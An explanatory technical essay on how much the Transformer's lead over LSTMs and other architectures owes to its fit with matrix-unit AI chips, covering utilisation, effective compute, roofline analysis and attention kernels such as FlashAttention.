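# How far AI progress depends on one architecture fitting today's chips

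## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, and the models then answer questions, write software and work through mathematics. Nearly all the models whose designs are public use the same one, the Transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017. Nearly all of them also run on chips that multiply large grids of numbers (matrices) very quickly, and a Transformer consists mostly of such multiplications.

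The Transformer's success therefore has at least two possible explanations, and both could be true. It may learn from text better than other designs, or it may suit the hardware companies can buy. How much each contributes matters for forecasting AI. If the advantage comes mostly from suiting the hardware, a rival design might catch up once someone writes the right software or builds the right chips for it. If it comes mostly from the design itself, more suitable hardware would not be enough, and a rival would have to learn better from the same amount of computation.

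### Two ways of handling a sequence

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer runs examples through the calculation, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The architecture is the pattern of the calculation. It specifies which numbers are multiplied together, in what order, and which results must be ready before the next step can start. Much of the Transformer's history depends on that last requirement.

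The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector before the main calculation begins.

The long short-term memory, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and was one of the standard designs for text until the Transformer displaced it. It is a recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and carries a memory of fixed size from each token to the next. In symbols, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), where h(t) is the memory after token t and x(t) is the token itself. The function f contains three gates, small calculations with outputs between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory is kept, how much new material is added, and how much is passed to the rest of the network.

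Because each memory depends on the previous one, h(t−1), a computer must calculate the memories one by one, even though it can calculate the vectors for all the tokens together. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Developers can partly get around this by training on many texts in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, points out that computer memory limits how many texts can be processed at once when they are long.

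Their design drops the recurrence. For every token the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query with the keys of the other positions, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. This operation is attention, and for a whole text it fits into one line of matrix arithmetic:

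Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, d is the length of a query or key vector, and the softmax function produces the weights. A mask hides later tokens so the network cannot use the token it is predicting. After attention, a second block of matrix multiplications processes each position separately.

Within a Transformer layer, the computation at position 500 doesn't require that layer's result at position 499. During training the whole text is already known, so a chip can work on all positions at once, which it can't do with an LSTM. When writing new text, both architectures generate one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

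Attention can process all positions in a text in parallel, but it has to compare every pair of them. According to Vaswani and colleagues, an attention layer needs on the order of n²·d operations for a text of n tokens and vectors of length d, in a constant number of sequential steps. A recurrent layer needs on the order of n·d² operations in n sequential steps. For a text of 1,000 tokens and vectors of length 1,000, both layers need about a billion operations, ignoring constant factors, but the recurrent layer has to perform them in a thousand sequential steps. At 10,000 tokens, attention needs ten times as many operations as recurrence, but it can still finish sooner if the chip can perform enough of them at once.

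Researchers have since loosened the LSTM's step-by-step constraint. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple, 2025) treats all the steps of a recurrent network as one large system of equations. The method guesses the memory at every step, corrects all the guesses together, and repeats; three rounds were enough for the networks tested. The researchers used it to train models of 7 billion parameters, with prediction quality comparable to Transformers of similar size. They first had to simplify the LSTM's internal connections, because the method would otherwise have required too much extra arithmetic. The bottleneck therefore applies to the LSTM as people used it in 2017, and is less of a fixed limit than many accounts of the Transformer's rise suggest.

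### Chips, kernels and utilisation

*AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an AI chip as one made to be fast and efficient at the calculations AI needs, and less so at others. An ordinary processor works through varied instructions largely in sequence, while an AI chip performs many identical, predictable calculations in parallel. AI chips also save transistors by storing numbers with fewer digits. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images. Google's tensor processing units are more specialised. The larger of the two original Transformers took three and a half days to train on eight Nvidia GPUs.

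A FLOP, the unit of computational work, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip's peak throughput is the highest rate it can reach on the operations it was built for. This peak depends on the number format. For example, the variant of Nvidia's B300 described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) peaks at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

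Real programs run well below a chip's peak arithmetic speed because the chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and in a large cluster the chips also have to exchange results. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) conclude in their survey, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, that peak arithmetic speed is rarely the only limit and that moving data is often the main one.

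How much of a chip's peak performance a developer gets depends heavily on kernels. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation, or several fused together, on a particular chip. It determines how the chip does the arithmetic, moves data to and from memory, and synchronises its parts. Even minor mistakes in a kernel can slow a program badly, according to *Kernel Foundry* (2026). *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that only a small group of specialists can write kernels well, and that most optimised kernels are proprietary.

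The Transformer benefited from existing kernels from the start. Vaswani and colleagues compared two forms of attention with similar theoretical complexity, and noted that the one they adopted is much faster in practice because it can use highly optimised matrix multiplication code.

Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a training run achieves. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) writes as

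utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP/s

Training a Transformer takes roughly six FLOP per token for each parameter in use: two for the pass that makes the prediction and four for the pass that works out the corrections. Utilisation counts only the arithmetic that the model requires. If the software discards intermediate results to save memory and then computes them again, the repeated work doesn't count. A chip can also look busy while its utilisation is low because it is waiting for data.

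Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large training runs in its method notes, *Estimation*. Utilisation can be lower, even on recent hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records 21 per cent in steady running, and 18 per cent when the slow warm-up after restarts is included.

### An identity for effective compute

A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. It can be estimated by multiplying the chip-time spent on training by the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. For example, OpenAI trained the image model ImageGPT for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI uses a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and assumes 30 per cent utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

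A FLOP spent on a better algorithm buys more, though, and accounting for that takes one more factor:

**effective compute = number of chips × peak throughput × time × utilisation × compute-equivalent gain**

The last term, g, is the factor by which an improvement cuts the FLOP needed for the same performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) count an architecture as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. The name comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, in which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) wanted a common measure for techniques that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They take a model trained on compute C, measure its performance with the technique added, and estimate the compute C′ that a model without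 the technique would need to match it. The gain is C′/C.

The same method works for architectures, with two complications. A gain is always relative to a baseline and a measure of performance, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cautions that this makes effective compute harder to pin down than a count of FLOP. A gain can also change with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute. Its experiments suggest that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as training runs get larger. A value of g is therefore incomplete without the size of the run.

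In the identity, peak throughput depends on the chip, and the compute-equivalent gain depends on the architecture and the rest of the training method. Utilisation depends on both the chip and the architecture, because it measures how well a particular calculation suits a particular chip, given the kernels and the network connecting the chips. The number of chips and the training time depend mostly on money, factory output and how long developers are willing to wait.

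The factors have also grown at different rates. For the most compute-intensive models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. Its estimate for utilisation, a factor of about 1.1 a year, comes from only 22 models and is left out of the main analysis. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a run at 40 per cent can improve by at most a factor of 2.5. It still matters when comparing architectures, because a new one with poor kernels could start at a small fraction of the Transformer's utilisation.

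A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the two kinds of advantage trade off. Suppose a laboratory trains for 100 days on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| | Transformer | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 20% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute-equivalent gain (g) | 1 | 3 |
| Effective compute (Transformer FLOP) | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |

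The new architecture learns three times as much per FLOP as the Transformer but performs half as many FLOP in the same time, so its net gain is 1.5. The number of chips, their peak speed and the training time are the same for both architectures and cancel, so the net gain is g × r. Here g is the gain in learning per FLOP, and r is relative utilisation, the new architecture's utilisation divided by the Transformer's on the same chips. If the laboratory only wanted to match the Transformer's result, it would finish in 67 days. If r were 1/3, the advantage would vanish, and a laboratory that compared only training times would conclude that the new architecture was no improvement. If better kernels later raised its utilisation to 40 per cent, the same as the Transformer's, the net gain would be the full factor of 3.

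Only the product of utilisation and g is informative about the pace of progress. A designer could raise utilisation by padding a network with matrix multiplications that contribute nothing to learning, but g would fall.

### Overhang and saturation

Hardware overhang is existing computing capacity that a better algorithm could use immediately, without new chips. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines the term similarly, as new algorithms exploiting existing computing power far more efficiently than before. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* has a slightly different emphasis, on a large stock of computers that owners could divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. In terms of the identity, the new algorithms in LessWrong's version raise the gain, while the diverted computers in AI Impacts' version raise the number of chips. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the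 software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful systems stay rare for a time.

Compute saturation has no settled meaning. Here it means that available chips are already in use, so compute grows only as fast as companies build new capacity. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which runs to December 2027, illustrates how a single company approaches that state. It projects that the world's stock of AI-relevant compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it by a factor of 1.5, so the company's compute will grow by a factor of about 3.4. That share cannot grow forever, and once it levels off, the company's compute will grow by a factor of only 2.25 a year, even if the company wants to spend more.

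A saturated world can still have an overhang. If every AI chip is running Transformers and someone finds an architecture that does three times as much with each FLOP on those same chips, the owners can switch to it without needing new chips.

### Three separate questions

The question of how far progress depends on one architecture fitting today's chips mixes together three that call for different evidence.

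How much did the Transformer's fit with today's chips contribute to its lead over the LSTM and later rivals? Answering this means finding what share of the lead came from utilisation and what share from g, by comparing the architectures at equal FLOP and then timing them on the same chips. The two shares may be hard to separate, because high utilisation lets a developer do larger training runs. If the Transformer's gain grows with scale, part of what looks like a better algorithm is the result of higher utilisation.

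One question is whether concentrating money and engineering on one design changes the pace of AI progress. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind set out both sides in an opinion piece for the blog Computer Architecture Today. If everyone improves the same kind of platform, the efficiencies compound. But chips built for the winning algorithms also make it expensive to try anything else, a worry known as the hardware lottery, and a single limitation of the favoured approach could then stall the field. The benefits show up in the Transformer's figures for utilisation and gain, but the drawbacks are harder to observe because they lie in designs that nobody developed far enough to measure.

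The effect of switching to a new architecture depends on which chips it needs. If it runs well on existing chips, r is close to one and the gain applies almost immediately to the chips already installed. If it needs different chips, g may be large, but the number of suitable chips starts near zero and grows only as fast as factories can make them.

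## Why Transformers run fast on today's chips

How fast an architecture runs on an AI chip depends mostly on how much of its arithmetic the chip's matrix units can do and how often it reuses each number it fetches from memory. Transformers do well on both in training, but they reuse each number much less when they generate text.

### Matrix units and general arithmetic units

A general arithmetic unit performs one multiplication and one addition at a time. It can handle almost any calculation, but the chip has to fetch numbers and issue an instruction for each step. A matrix unit takes a block of numbers from each of two matrices and does all the multiplications and additions for their product in one operation. Fetching numbers and issuing instructions then add much less overhead per FLOP, so designers can fit far more arithmetic onto a chip.

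Nvidia introduced its matrix units, called Tensor Cores, in 2017 with the V100 GPU. Each V100 Tensor Core can multiply two 4 × 4 blocks in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. Nvidia's datasheet lists 640 Tensor Cores and 5,120 general units, so the matrix units can perform 40,960 of these steps per cycle, eight times as many as the 5,120 that the general units can perform. The gap has grown since then. The rates below are peaks, in trillions of FLOP/s.

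| Chip | Matrix units, 16-bit | General units, 32-bit | Ratio | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 15.7 | 8 | 0.9 |
| H100 | 989 | 67 | 15 | 3.35 |
| Blackwell GPU (in the GB200) | 2,500 | 80 | 31 | 8 |
| Growth, V100 to Blackwell | 20× | 5.1× | 3.9× | 8.9× |

These figures are Nvidia's specifications with one correction. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 on 16-bit numbers, but this assumes that the developer has set half the weights to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and Nvidia's white paper on the H100's design lists the rate without zeroed weights as half the advertised one. Nvidia gives 10,000 trillion FLOP/s for the GB200, which combines two Blackwell GPUs. Halving that once for the single GPU and again for the zeros gives 2,500 trillion, which matches the value Subramanian, Rrapaj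 and colleagues use to predict training times in *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models*.

Between the V100 and Blackwell, matrix throughput grew by a factor of 20 and general arithmetic throughput by a factor of about 5. An architecture that did no matrix multiplication would have sped up about five times if arithmetic limited its speed, or nine times if memory bandwidth did. Only architectures built from matrix products could use the rest of the improvement.

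The ratios in the table somewhat overstate the gap, because they compare matrix units in 16-bit arithmetic with general units in 32-bit, and general units are also faster in 16-bit. For the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, Subramanian and colleagues list 16-bit speeds of 134 trillion FLOP/s on the general units and 990 trillion on the matrix units, a ratio of about 7. But programs often keep 32-bit precision for steps that are sensitive to rounding, such as the softmax, so in practice the general units are between 7 and 15 times slower.

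Nvidia's later chips have moved further in the same direction. According to Nvidia, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs has the same 16-bit matrix rate and memory bandwidth as the equivalent GB200 rack, and almost the same general 32-bit rate. Its 4-bit matrix rate is 50 per cent higher. Its rate on the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations need fell from 2,880 trillion FLOP/s to 100 trillion.

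The Transformer's first success, however, came on chips without matrix units. Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on Nvidia P100s, which had no Tensor Cores. Parallelism across positions and existing matrix multiplication code were already useful on those chips. Tensor Cores arrived with the next generation, the V100, and widened the advantage.

### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate how far memory traffic holds a chip below its peak rate:

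**attainable rate = min(peak throughput, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a calculation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. At low intensity, memory bandwidth limits the calculation, and the attainable rate rises in proportion to intensity until it levels off at the chip's peak arithmetic throughput. It levels off where intensity equals peak throughput divided by bandwidth, which for the H100 is 989 TFLOP/s divided by 3.35 TB/s, or about 295 FLOP per byte. This threshold was about 139 for the V100 and is about 313 for Blackwell, so a program now has to do more than twice as much arithmetic per byte as it did on the V100 to keep the matrix units busy.

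Multiplying two large matrices passes this test easily. For two n × n matrices, it takes (2n − 1)n² FLOP, or roughly 2n³, by the formula Subramanian and colleagues use. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, at two bytes per 16-bit number, so it moves 6n² bytes if it transfers each matrix only once. The intensity is therefore about 2n³ / 6n² = n/3 FLOP per byte. On an H100, arithmetic limits speed once n exceeds about 885.

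Adding two matrices element by element is at the other extreme. Each addition is one FLOP and moves six bytes, two for each number read and two for the result, so the intensity is 1/6 FLOP per byte whatever the size of the matrices. At that intensity, an H100 can do at most 0.56 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.06 per cent of its matrix peak. Faster general units would not help, because they would spend more than 99 per cent of the time waiting for memory.

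For n = 4,096, the model gives 139 microseconds for the multiplication and 30 for the addition. The multiplication requires 8,192 times as many FLOP but takes less than five times as long.

The roofline model gives an upper limit on speed that real programs don't reach. It assumes that the chip can move data and calculate at the same time without either slowing the other, and it leaves out the time needed to start an operation. The H100 has a dedicated unit that copies blocks of data in the background while the arithmetic units work, which brings programs closer to the limit, though they still fall short of it.

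### One weight matrix in two architectures

An LSTM also consists mostly of matrix multiplication, since its gates multiply the memory and the incoming token by matrices of weights. Tensor Cores can run it, but the matrices it multiplies are very thin.

An LSTM and a Transformer can both use a weight matrix of 1,024 × 4,096 numbers in 16-bit format. In an LSTM with a memory of 1,024 numbers, a matrix of this size holds all the weights that act on the previous memory. In a Transformer of the same width, it could be the first matrix in the block that processes each position separately. In this example, both models train on a batch of 32 texts, each 1,024 tokens long.

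The Transformer has the vectors for all 32,768 tokens available, so it can multiply them by the weight matrix together. This takes about 800 arithmetic operations per byte moved, counting inputs, weights and outputs. That is far above 295, the point beyond which an H100 is limited by its arithmetic speed rather than its memory bandwidth.

The LSTM has only 32 vectors to multiply at each step, one per text, and must finish the step before starting on the next token. Each weight occupies two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per text. That makes 64 FLOP for two bytes, an intensity of 32 FLOP per byte, so the intensity of an LSTM step is close to the batch size. (Counting the bytes for the memories lowers it to about 31.) The chip has to load the same weights again for every token, 1,024 times in all. At this intensity, an H100 reaches about 11 per cent of its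 peak.

The same calculation gives 23 per cent on a V100 and 10 per cent on a Blackwell GPU. An LSTM trained this way got faster with each new chip, but only as fast as memory bandwidth grew, by a factor of 8.9 over the period, while the Transformer could speed up by a factor of up to 20.

There are several ways to improve on 11 per cent. The simplest is to multiply all the tokens by their weights at once, as a Transformer does, which is possible in training because the whole text is known in advance. This is half of an LSTM's work, and the other half is multiplying the previous memory by weights. If the token half ran at peak speed and the memory half at 11 per cent, the average would be about 20 per cent.

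Larger batches help the recurrent half. With 128 texts the limit rises to 43 per cent, and with 295 the LSTM would reach the corner of the roofline. But it is difficult to supply that many texts to every chip in a large cluster. Subramanian and colleagues model one arrangement in which 16,384 Blackwell GPUs share 4,096 texts per update. The GPUs form 32 groups of 512, and each group holds one copy of the model and receives only 128 texts. An LSTM divided up in the same way could reach at most 41 per cent of peak in its recurrent half. The Transformer in this arrangement takes the texts one at a time, because a single text of 2,048 tokens gives it enough rows to multiply. A developer could put more text into each update, but beyond some point the extra text improves each update very little.

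Another option is to keep the weights on the chip. The example matrix takes 8.4 MB, and the H100's registers (the small memories beside the arithmetic units) hold about 34 MB in total. A kernel that loaded the weights once and kept them there for the whole text would remove nearly all the memory traffic, so bandwidth would no longer be the limit.

Other limits would take over. At peak speed, the arithmetic for one step would take only 0.27 microseconds, but the parts of the chip would then have to exchange results before any of them could continue. One step also has too little work to fill the chip. Nvidia's software divides the result of a matrix product into blocks, and the most efficient block has 128 rows and 256 columns, according to *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (Anthony, Hatef and colleagues, 2024). The LSTM's result for one step has 32 rows and 4,096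 columns, which makes only 16 blocks, each three-quarters empty, to share among an H100's 132 processors. Smaller blocks would spread the work more evenly but use each matrix unit less efficiently.

Large LSTMs, by contrast, have too many weights to fit in one chip's registers. An LSTM with a memory of 8,192 numbers has 537 MB of recurrent weights, and holding them would take the registers of 16 H100s. Those chips would then have to exchange results after every token.

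### What a little non-matrix work costs

Besides computing matrix products, each Transformer layer rescales its numbers to keep them in a stable range, computes the softmax, and adds results together. These additional steps account for very few FLOP but take a surprising amount of time.

Suppose that matrix units perform 99 per cent of the operations, that general units, which are 15 times slower, perform the other 1 per cent, and that the two never run at the same time. If the matrix units could have done everything in 100 seconds, their share takes 99 seconds and the rest takes 15, so 1 per cent of the operations takes 13 per cent of the 114-second total. That percentage rises as matrix units get faster relative to general units, from 7 or 8 per cent with the V100's ratio of 8 to 24 per cent with Blackwell's ratio of 31.

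Memory traffic makes the problem worse. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed one layer of BERT-large, an early Google Transformer, during training on a V100 with standard PyTorch and a batch of eight 512-token texts. Matrix products made up 99.80 per cent of the FLOP but 61 per cent of the running time. Normalisation steps, including the softmax, made up 0.17 per cent of the FLOP and 25.5 per cent of the time, and simple element-by-element steps made up 0.03 per cent and 13.5 per cent.

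The 0.2 per cent of operations that ran on the general units took 39 per cent of the time, and the chip spent most of that time moving numbers to and from memory. The general units' slower arithmetic explains very little of the 39 per cent. With arithmetic 8 times slower, these operations should have taken less than 2 per cent of the time.

Ivanov and colleagues then fused neighbouring steps, so that intermediate results could stay on the chip, and rearranged the data in memory. The layer ran 1.30 times as fast as in PyTorch, and the whole model 1.19 times as fast. The speedup over DeepSpeed, a library that Microsoft's engineers had already tuned by hand, was only 1.08 times. A good part of the loss in 2020 therefore came from software, which engineers were able to fix.

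Larger Transformers also fit today's chips better, because matrix products take up a larger share of their running time. The arithmetic in a layer's main matrix products grows with the square of the model's width, while the element-by-element work grows only in proportion to the width. Anthony and colleagues found that matrix products took 68.3 per cent of a layer's running time in medium-sized Transformers and 94.9 per cent in large ones.

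Attention itself is one of the weaker matches for today's chips. The query and key vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers, and multiplying them produces a large table of scores, one for each pair of positions. With vectors of 64 numbers and a text of 2,048 tokens, the intensity is only about 60 FLOP per byte if the chip writes the whole table to memory. FlashAttention, a specialised kernel, avoids writing it out. Also, when a large model processes short texts, nearly all the arithmetic is in plain matrix products that don't compare tokens. Anthony and colleagues give attention's extra arithmetic as s/(6h) of the arithmetic in the rest of the layer, where s is the length of the text and h the width of the model. For the trillion-parameter model that Subramanian and colleagues study, with 2,048 tokens and a width of 25,600, this is 1.3 per cent.

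### How much the shape of a Transformer matters

Some Transformers suit the chip better than others of the same size. Anthony and colleagues compared Transformers with nearly the same number of parameters but different dimensions, and found that those with efficient dimensions ran up to 39 per cent faster.

Their main example is the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. It splits attention into 32 parallel parts, called heads, and each head works with vectors of 80 numbers. The A100, Nvidia's GPU between the V100 and the H100, uses its Tensor Cores fully only when the dimensions of a matrix are multiples of 64. Using 20 heads would lengthen the vectors to 128 numbers without changing the number of parameters. By following their rules, the researchers made the model run 1.18 times as fast. The makers of several later models, including GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia,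 had copied the slower shape, often to allow a clean comparison with the original.

Matrix dimensions can also leave whole processors on the chip idle. An A100 has 108 processors, each of which computes one block of a matrix product at a time. If the product divides into 109 blocks, the chip needs two rounds, and 107 processors are idle in the second.

It is less certain that reshaping a model preserves its accuracy. The paper describes the faster shapes as doing so, but it also warns that using fewer heads may reduce accuracy. Its most direct evidence is Pythia-1B, which has fewer heads and layers than the smaller Pythia-410M and runs faster for its size, while its prediction error stays on the trend for the Pythia family. However, this is only one model, and the family wasn't designed to test how shape affects accuracy.

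If dimensions alone can change a Transformer's speed by 20 to 40 per cent, a new architecture that runs 20 per cent slower than a Transformer in a test may be slower only because its dimensions suit the chip poorly.

### Utilisation in large training runs

In 2019, Nvidia's Megatron project, a careful effort to train large Transformers, reported about 30 per cent of peak speed on V100s, which Ivanov and colleagues cite as evidence of how much room was left for improvement. For the A100, Subramanian and colleagues give an example in which training a trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens takes 84 days on 3,072 GPUs. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The GPUs could have performed 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time at peak speed, so utilisation is about 39 per cent. Both figures fall within Epoch AI's typical range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives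 the most recent figure, which is lower, at 21 per cent on the B300 in 2026.

These figures show no steady rise in utilisation as engineers gained experience with Transformers, though one run isn't enough to establish a trend. Newer chips need more FLOP per byte to reach the same utilisation, and non-matrix work lowers their utilisation more, so engineers may have had to keep improving their software just to stay at the same percentage.

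Each chip still does far more work than before. Thirty per cent of a V100's peak is about 38 trillion FLOP/s, and 21 per cent of a B300's is about 470 trillion. The B300 figure is also nearly six times the peak of the general units on a Blackwell GPU, so even a poorly utilised Transformer on a new chip performs far more operations per second than anything that can't use the matrix units.

Much of the missing utilisation comes from coordinating many chips rather than from the architecture's fit to a single chip. Subramanian and colleagues model the training of a trillion-parameter Transformer on different numbers of Blackwell GPUs. The chips spend 91 per cent of the time computing when there are 512 of them, but 53 per cent when there are 16,384. Most of the remaining time goes on waiting for other chips to finish or exchanging data with them. These shares come from a calculation that searches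 for the best arrangement, and a real cluster would also lose time to failures and restarts.

Measured utilisation for large LSTMs on recent chips is hard to find, partly because so few developers train them. An estimate of relative utilisation therefore has to rest on the roofline model. Assume that an LSTM would lose the same proportion of its attainable rate to networks and other overheads as a Transformer does. Relative utilisation (r) is then the ratio of the two attainable rates, and a well-shaped Transformer's is close to peak:

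| Case, on an H100 | Estimated r of an LSTM |
|---|---|
| Small LSTM, each step started separately | about 0.03 |
| 32 texts per copy of the model | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 128 texts per copy of the model | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The lower value in each range covers the recurrent half of the arithmetic, and the higher one averages in the half that software can do in advance. The first row uses a start-up time of 20 microseconds per matrix product, Subramanian and colleagues' rough allowance for the inefficiency of small matrices. A step that needs 0.27 microseconds of arithmetic then runs at about 1 per cent of peak, compared with 40 per cent for a typical Transformer. The start-up time makes little difference in a wide LSTM, because loading the weights takes 160 microseconds.

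All of these values are estimates. The assumption about overheads probably favours the LSTM, because if its weights were spread across several chips, the chips would have to wait for one another at every token. A kernel that kept the weights on the chip could do better than the value in the second row, at least for a small model. For a large LSTM with ordinary batches, 0.1 to 0.2 seems a reasonable guess. At 0.15, the LSTM would have to learn almost seven times as much per FLOP as a Transformer to keep up. The estimate doesn't apply to recurrent networks trained with methods such as ParaRNN, which process many steps together.

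### Where the fit breaks down

A Transformer reads a user's prompt in parallel, as it does a training text, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do this. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and Xu and colleagues point out that memory bandwidth limits the speed of this phase.

The calculation is the same as for the LSTM. A Transformer with 7 billion parameters in 16-bit format occupies 14 GB. To produce one token for one user, an H100 has to read all 14 GB, which takes 4.2 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s and limits it to about 240 tokens a second. The chip performs only two FLOP for each two-byte weight it reads, so the intensity is 1 FLOP per byte and the chip runs at about 0.3 per cent of its matrix peak. Serving 32 users together raises the intensity to nearly 32 and the attainable rate to 11 per cent of the peak, the same as for the LSTM in training.

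Long texts make the memory bottleneck worse. For each new token, attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the chip stores and reads back every time. If the model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and every head has its own keys and values, they take up about half a megabyte per token, or 4.2 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens. Users can share the weights, but each user's text has its own keys and values, so serving more people at once doesn't reduce this traffic per person. With eight users at that length, the chip reads 34 GB of keys and values in addition to the 14 GB of weights. The overall intensity is about 3 operations per byte, and adding a ninth or tenth user barely raises it. Thirty-two users would need 134 GB for keys and values alone, more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100.

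An LSTM generating text also has to read all its weights for every token, so it shares the first problem. It avoids the second because its memory has a fixed size. Its utilisation is therefore lower than a Transformer's in training, but the gap mostly disappears in generation, and for long texts the LSTM's utilisation could even be higher. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, also involves a lot of generation, so part of the Transformer's weakness carries over into training.

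Hardware and model designers have both found ways to reduce the time that generation spends reading from memory. The H200 does matrix arithmetic at the same rate as the H100 but has 43 per cent more memory bandwidth. The extra bandwidth could speed up generation by as much as 43 per cent, though it does almost nothing for a large matrix product. Many newer Transformers shrink the store of keys and values by letting several heads share one set.

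The best shape for generation can also differ from the best shape for training. In *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for language models that would run well on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. Such a device usually serves one user at a time, so it has to keep reloading the weights from memory. The number of weights grows in proportion to a model's depth but with the square of its width, so widening a model quickly adds to what the device must reload. The researchers evaluated 1,942 architectures on the device, trained 170 of them on 10 billion tokens each, and used the results to predict the trade-off between speed and prediction error. At the same speed as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Transformer from Alibaba, their chosen design had 19 per cent lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly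 a model predicts text. The result shows that fitting a model's dimensions to the memory it will run on can matter a great deal, though it comes from small models on a small device, and data centres can serve many users each time they load the weights.

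## What specialised kernels add, and what a new architecture must pay for them

Attention runs well because specialists have rewritten its kernel for each new generation of Nvidia chips since 2022. A new architecture starts without that work, so its first speed tests partly measure how much engineering it has received.

### How FlashAttention works

A straightforward attention program first multiplies queries by keys and writes the scores to main memory. It then reads the scores back, applies the softmax and writes out the resulting weights. Finally, it reads the weights and multiplies them by the values. For a text of 1,024 tokens, each head has a table of about a million scores. With 16 heads and a batch of 64 texts, the tables together take up 2.1 GB in 16-bit format, and the chip moves that much data four times before the backward pass begins.

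*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to avoid storing these tables. Each of the A100's 108 processors has 192 KB of on-chip memory, and together these memories deliver data about ten times as fast as main memory. The FlashAttention kernel cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks, or tiles, small enough to fit in on-chip memory. It then does all three steps on one pair of blocks before loading the next.

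The softmax makes this difficult. Each weight is an exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole row, and the kernel doesn't know that sum until it has seen every key. It therefore keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of values (o). Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from overflowing. When a new block arrives with scores s and values v, the kernel updates them as follows:

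m′ = max(m, largest s)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(s − m′) v

Suppose the first block has scores 1 and 3, with values 10 and 20. The largest score is 3, so the sum of the weights is ℓ = e⁻² + 1 = 1.135 and the weighted sum of the values is o = 21.35. The second block has scores 5 and 2, with values 30 and 40. The maximum rises to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old ℓ and o by e⁻² and adds the new terms, which gives ℓ = 1.203 and o = 34.88. The output is o/ℓ, or about 29.0, the same result as an ordinary softmax over all four scores. The kernel can discard each block of scores as soon as it has used it.

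Training uses the attention weights a second time, to calculate the gradients. FlashAttention recomputes them from the queries and keys instead of storing them. In a test on an A100 GPU, this required 13 per cent more floating-point operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

The gain for a whole model was smaller but still large. On eight A100s, the small version of GPT-2 took 4.7 days to train with Nvidia's Megatron software and 2.7 days with FlashAttention, and reached the same perplexity of 18.2. The model was the same, so the whole 1.7-fold speedup came from better utilisation. Dao and colleagues then used the saved time to train on texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. Training took 3.6 days, still less than with Megatron, and perplexity fell to 17.5. A kernel can therefore also improve learning indirectly, by making a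 better configuration practical.

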